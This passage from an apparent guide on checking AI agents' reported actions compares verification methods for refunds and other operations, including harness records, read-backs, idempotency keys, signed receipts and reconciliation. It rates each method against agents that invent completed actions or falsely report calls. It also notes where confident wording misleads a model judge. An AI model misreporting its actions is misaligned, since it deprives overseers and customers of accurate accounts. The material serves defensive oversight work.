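| Model judge | Can't see the outside system | May notice a contradiction in the transcript | May notice a missing call, but confident wording can mislead it | Can't detect it from the transcript | Seconds of model time; needs nothing |
| Immediate read-back | Settles it only with a strong read and no request in flight | Shows a wrong amount or target | Shows no refund, but not whether the agent sent a request | Exposes a false reply if the record is correct | One read; needs a strong read |
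| Bounded waiting | Settles it once every possible delay has passed | Shows it, but later | Shows it, but later | Same as read-back | Minutes to hours; needs a known limit on delays |
| Keys with retry | Makes a repeat safe | Recovers a lost request, but repeats a wrong amount | Can produce the missing refund, but doesn't expose the invention | May return the same false reply | One more request; needs keys that outlast the retries |
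| Harness record | Shows that a request went out | Shows the request and any refusal | Exposes a missing call if there is no other route | Preserves the false reply | A saved entry before and after each call; needs nothing |
| Service-signed receipt | Shows how the service handled the request, even if searches lag | Shows which request arrived and any refusal | A missing receipt is strong evidence if publication is reliable | Proves what the service claimed, not that it was true | Little computing; needs a service that signs, which is rare |
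| Reconciliation | Settles it when the books are complete | Finds wrong amounts and duplicates | Finds intended refunds that don't exist | Finds it if a second source, such as a bank statement, disagrees | Hours to days, plus staff time; needs a complete list with the shop's references |

The harness record is the most useful method for the effort it takes, because it exposes a missing call within seconds and doesn't need the service's cooperation. Receipts signed by the harness, such as those in Basu's design, belong in the same row. The record's main weakness is that it can't reveal when a service misreports what it did. To catch that, the overseer needs a source that doesn't depend on the service's reply. For money, the bank statement is usually the best one available.

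Keys do a different job from the rest, because they let a shop pay the customer on time and investigate the agent afterwards.

### Minimum checks by type of action

For low-stakes actions that are easy to reverse, such as adding a tag to a ticket, it is enough to check the harness record for every call and do a read-back on a small sample. If the sample reveals false reports, the shop can check more. The agent should write "requested" unless it has a reply that supports "done".

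A refund needs at least an intention saved before the call, with a reference and a key that the model can't change. A program other than the agent must also read the main record before anyone tells the customer that the refund exists. Any repeat should use the original key, and reconciliation should run daily. If the service offers neither keys nor a strong read, a person should settle unknown outcomes above an amount that the shop chooses in advance.

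Irreversible actions, such as bank transfers, mass emails and permanent deletions, need most of their safeguards before they run. The approval should name the exact result and work only once, as in Zhang and colleagues' system, and the harness should hold the action until every earlier step has a known outcome. If the service accepts no key, the harness should send the request once, with automatic retries turned off. If the outcome is then unknown, the harness should refer it to a person, and nobody should repeat the action until the service confirms that the first request can no longer take effect.
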